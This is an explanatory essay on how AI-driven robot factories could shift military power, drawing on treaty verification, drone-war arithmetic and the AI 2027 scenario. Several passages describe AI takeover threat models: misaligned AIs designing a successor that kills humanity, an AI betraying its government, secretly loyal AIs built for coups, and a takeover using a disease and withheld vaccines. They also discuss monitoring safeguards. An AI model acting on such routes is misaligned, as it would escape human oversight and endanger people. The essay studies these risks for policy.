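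Protecting factories also slows growth. Suppose that burying them, spreading them out and duplicating their power supplies made each one 20 percent more expensive, and that doubling the industry took 14.4 months instead of 12. After four years the industry would be 10 times its original size instead of 16. A government in a close race might leave its factories exposed to avoid that loss, which would make an early attack more tempting to its rival.

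Some protective measures conflict with others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country could reassure its rivals by leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack, but it could not then protect that infrastructure. Mueller favours measures that make a country safer without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack.

### What a treaty could limit

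A treaty could avert a preventive war without stopping industrial growth. In the example, spreading the shift in power over three periods instead of one would be enough. But each side would need to check that the other was complying.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost identical, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell them apart would learn valuable secrets. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station, by contrast, without learning much about a country's army. But Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make inspection more acceptable.

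Robot factories are easy to count but hard to classify, because the same production line might make tractors one month and drones the next. Because they would be part of the wider economy, inspecting them would also reveal a lot about it. A limit on drones alone would give little warning of cheating. If a treaty allowed each side a million drones, but one side's civilian factories could switch to making 10 million a year after two months of preparation, that side could double its force in a little over three months.

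Large weapons are easier to limit than small drones, which an army can hide in shipping containers. Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments can also choose to make weapons recognisable. Long-range missiles and space rockets at first used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading AI states and companies make military AI recognisable too, for example by requiring it to run on distinctive hardware or carry a digital mark. This could help inspectors identify drones that a government had declared, but not ones it had hidden.

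Counting chips may be more promising. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposes that countries account for how they use most of their computing power, leaving only a small amount unexplained. Robots also need computing power. On Binder's central figures, eight AI chips can control about 30 robots, so a country with 270,000 unexplained chips could run about a million secret robots. The method would become less reliable if robots could run on simpler chips that many companies make.

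On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

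Rules on how weapons choose their targets would slow an attack by a very large drone force if they required a person to approve each target, but they would not limit how many drones or factories a country could build. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a government could remove the approval step with a software update. The rules may also come late. If the experts take the full two years, they will finish in November 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work by then.

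## How a conflict could end, and who would control the winning force

If neither deterrence nor a treaty prevented a war between two countries with advanced AI, the result would depend heavily on how much more one side could produce. The table compares three sizes of lead, using illustrative scenarios rather than forecasts. In each scenario, both countries started at the same size, output doubles every year, and the leader spends 10 percent of its output on weapons.

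| Leader's output ÷ rival's | Head start needed | Quality advantage the extra numbers could offset (square law) | Share of output the rival must spend on weapons to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 months | 1.4 to 1 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 years | 16 to 1 | 40% |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10,000 to 1 | Impossible |

### Three sizes of lead

With a lead of only 20 percent, a long war of attrition is most likely. Both sides could replace their losses, and hidden defenders with cheap drones would inflict heavy losses on every advance, as in Ukraine. Small improvements could outweigh the leader's extra production. Suppose the leader launches 120 drones for every 100 its rival launches, and each side stops 80 percent. If the rival raised its interception rate to 84 percent, about 19 drones would reach it for every 20 that reached the leader.

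The weaker side should therefore defend rather than attack, spend more of its output on weapons, and strike at something the leader's factories cannot run without. The most important assumption is that the two sides fight equally well, because better tactics could easily be worth more than 20 percent.

Two countries that are roughly equal overall could also have very different strengths. In the online scenario *a 2032 takeoff story*, China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots between 2028 and 2030, but five times behind in capital and computing power. In a war between two such countries, each would try to win before the other could make up for its weaknesses.

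A fourfold lead in drones could let one side coerce the other. If the rival's defences could stop 1,000 drones a day, a leader that launched 4,000 a day would get 3,000 through. The leader could destroy power stations and refineries, then offer to stop in return for a disputed island or a limit on robot factories.

Complete surrender is less likely. Japan fought the United States for more than three and a half years, although American GDP was over six times Japan's in 1942. A country facing a fourfold lead could also mobilise by spending 40 percent of its output on weapons. Every major power in the Second World War except Italy devoted a larger share than that to the war at its peak. The country's other good options are to find allies and keep its nuclear weapons safe. The scenario depends most on whether the leading country can bomb a nuclear power's economy without provoking nuclear retaliation.

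A side with a hundredfold lead in production could lose fifty drones for every one it destroyed and still have half its production left. A government without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally would have little reason to fight, and might surrender after a demonstration of force. But the American defeat in Vietnam suggests that the stronger side would also have to care enough to use its strength.

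The weaker country would have its best chance years earlier, when it could still copy the technology or bargain from a stronger position. A hundredfold lead is most plausible against a country that has not automated at all.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The fullest published account of such a contest is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In August 2027, the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips, while the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if China expected to reach superintelligence three months after the United States, it might give up, attack American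 data centres or seek a deal.

OpenBrain then finds evidence that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The story has two endings, depending on whether the company keeps using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue. China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the United States is ahead and refuses. In 2028 both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and many regulations do not apply. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones would take about a year to double on their own, but they grow faster by buying from the rest of the economy.

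By 2029, the two countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, new missile interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept. They agree to end the build-up and replace their AIs with a successor that the AIs design together. But both AIs are misaligned, and the successor serves them. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

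In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and builds a more transparent AI. It loses its lead, but the government merges American projects, which gives them five times China's computing power. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so OpenBrain calculates that converting a tenth of the car factories could produce 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain expects to make a million a month by mid-2028. The Pentagon gets first priority for the robots, but the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

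The U.S. president at first tries to win outright, but the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that July. In 2030 China's AI betrays the Communist Party, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

The United States and China do not go to war in either ending. The build-up gives each side bargaining power, but who wins depends on who controls the AI. The scenario is therefore better evidence of how its authors think a race could go wrong than of what a larger drone force could achieve.

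### Revisions and criticisms

Forecasts of AI research progress, which do not cover factories, have moved away from the scenario and then back toward it. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 at less than 50 percent.

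Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario has a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he and his co-authors began writing in early 2024. He now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely. The November update adds that China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced AI, and perhaps the AI itself. Both changes make near parity more plausible than the scenario suggests. Ferguson goes further and argues that combining AI with drones and robots could rapidly shift the balance of power towards China.

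The production figures are more doubtful than the AI forecasts. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or about 20 times the number of industrial robots the world's factories installed in 2025, although the scenario's figure also includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. That would cut the three years America took to about seven months. The project acknowledges great uncertainty about this.

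The case for rapid industrial doubling includes an estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs less than a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. This is weak evidence that industry could copy itself in a year, because the factory buys many of its parts from suppliers and produces cars rather than the equipment needed to make more cars.

A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Making 100 million would take a little over eight years at a constant million a month, or about three years if production started at that rate and doubled every year. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon robots could build robots. In tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian account of a *Guardian* story, the risk expert Malcolm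 Murray says AI would also need many more practical skills to cope with the real world's complexity.

The military claims have even less support. The scenario's notes suggest that a few thousand underwater drones could follow every enemy missile submarine and be ready to attack them all at once. That might be enough drones if they could find each submarine as it left port and never lose it, but searching the open ocean could take more than a million.

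### Defeating an army and governing a country

To control a country after destroying its army, the winner still has to stop attacks, collect rubbish, run courts and persuade residents to obey. By a common rule of thumb, an occupier needs 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 1.4 billion people, that is 28 million, far more than any army has.

Robots could remove this shortage. Factories that made a million robots a month could supply 28 million in a little over two years. If each robot worked three shifts, about nine months of production would be enough. AI could also watch every camera and translate every conversation. But whenever it mistook a civilian for a fighter, it would turn people against the occupier. The resistance could use cheap drones too. One question in the Perry World House collection is whether advanced AI will mainly spread destructive capabilities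 to more people. Robots would probably help the occupier more with suppressing the population than with winning its cooperation.

The winner could avoid much of the work of governing a defeated country by leaving its government in place. After 1945 the United States ran its occupation of Japan largely through Japanese officials. A leader with a huge drone force could demand disarmament, inspections or mining rights and threaten to resume bombing if the government refused. This would work only if the government could make its own people comply.

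Automation also changes what a conqueror might want, because an economy run by robots needs land, minerals and energy but not local workers. The conqueror could seize a mine or a desert and keep the residents out, which is much easier than governing them, and would have less reason to treat them well. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI first fills its own zones with factories, then builds around human settlements, and finally kills the people in the way.

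### Outcomes short of conquest

The leader might become dominant without fighting, by outgrowing the other countries. Davidson points out in the Forethought essay that this would not break any international norms. Weaker countries would keep their territory but might depend on the leader for most advanced goods.

Such dominance could be temporary, because rivals could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. But the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead.

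It is less clear that a race into space could create dominance. A country with 60 percent of world output that claimed 60 percent of space's resources would be no further ahead. It would extend its lead only if arriving first let it exclude others. Rivals that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to stop its rockets. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, but rivals would find it hard to hold a much stronger country to that promise later.

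Weaker countries could also form an alliance against the leader. In the fourfold scenario, the rival would need partners with three times its own output to match the leader. The rest of the world now produces three times as much as the United States, so a large enough alliance is possible in theory. But it would have to form before the leader's advantage grew too large, and the leader could offer individual members robots in return for staying out.

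Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to outgrowing other democracies, because it would make everyone poorer and conflict with American values. If the United States instead shared its technology with those democracies, any alliance against it would be weaker, but they would have their own robot factories.

A negotiated settlement could leave the rival's government in place while favouring the side that is ahead. In *AI 2027*, both countries enforce such a settlement by gradually replacing their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first priority is to uphold the treaty. A side that cheats after replacing 30 percent of its chips has to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its enemy's.

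This could solve the commitment problem that makes preventive war tempting, because even the stronger side could not easily break its promise. But both governments would have to trust an AI they might not fully understand. In the race ending, the same method puts the misaligned AIs in charge of both countries.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, now recommend making a deal much earlier. Their *AI 2040* (2026) describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two countries would agree to a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries developed AI gradually.

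Even under this plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. A treaty that limited only AI would therefore leave plenty of room for a race in robots and factories.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military activity. The United States has stronger legal institutions but less power to direct companies quickly.

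### Who would control the robots?

Even if one country clearly won, its government might not be in charge. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup or fire on their own people, but an automated force has no soldiers to refuse, so whoever controls its software controls the force.

The AI Futures Project describes two ways a small group could exploit this. A president or a company's chief executive could openly claim the right to command the AI. Or insiders could secretly train it to be loyal to them, and it could build the same loyalty into its successors. The first method could lead to the second. If the AI had to obey the chief executive, the executive could order it to make the next version secretly obedient. The AI Futures Project thinks this order would probably be legal. Once the armed forces used that version for their drones, the plotters would control a military force.

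Davidson argues that a coup could also make an industrial lead more likely, because a small group in full control could stop companies from selling their technology abroad. The group might accept lower income at home to dominate other countries later.

A company could try something similar without a coup, though Davidson considers this unlikely. It would gain a monopoly on advanced AI, then fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services while it built factories.

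An elected government could also become less accountable. Binder argues that rulers have had to consider their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If robots did the work and the fighting, every state could fund itself without taxing its people, as some oil-rich states can. Binder doesn't think this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions, and its government still needed people to work and serve in the army.

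The AI itself might end up in control. Lifland argues in the AXRP interview that a misaligned AI would probably stay inside its company, because if it escaped it would have few chips and a high risk of being discovered. If it stayed, it could design its own successor, advise the government and eventually direct the robots that people built for their own defence.

An AI might try to take over before it has a robot army. Zvi reports that in November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Robot factories could not grow much in that time, and people would still be running the power stations that the AI needed. Lifland mentions that an AI might get people's help by releasing a disease and giving the vaccine only to countries that agree to cooperate. Large-scale robotics would make a takeover more dangerous because the AI would no longer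 need anyone's help.

### Safeguards against a coup

*AI 2027* proposes several safeguards. Developers could train military AI to follow the law and test whether it would help with a coup. They could also train AIs that do research to refuse to secretly change another AI's goals. Governments could give several groups access to the same capabilities and require many people to monitor the most dangerous ones.

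In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI, and every member can read the others' conversations with it. This makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest, but does not stop the whole committee from seizing power. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

Using several companies' AI could also help. Lifland thinks this would create more centres of power that could check one another, although a company the government favoured might crush its competitors. Suppose three unrelated AIs each controlled a third of a country's drones. Plotters who captured one AI would face twice as many drones as they controlled, which under the square law would have four times the strength. This protection would disappear if the other two AIs cooperated with the plotters or shared the same hidden flaw. Dividing control would also make it harder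 for the drones to work together in a war.

Another proposal is to train military AI to stay out of an unclear constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only while those soldiers are strong enough to affect the outcome. If the American armed forces received 100,000 robots a month, the robots would outnumber the country's roughly 1.3 million active troops after 13 months. Before then, the government would need to settle who could change the robots' software.
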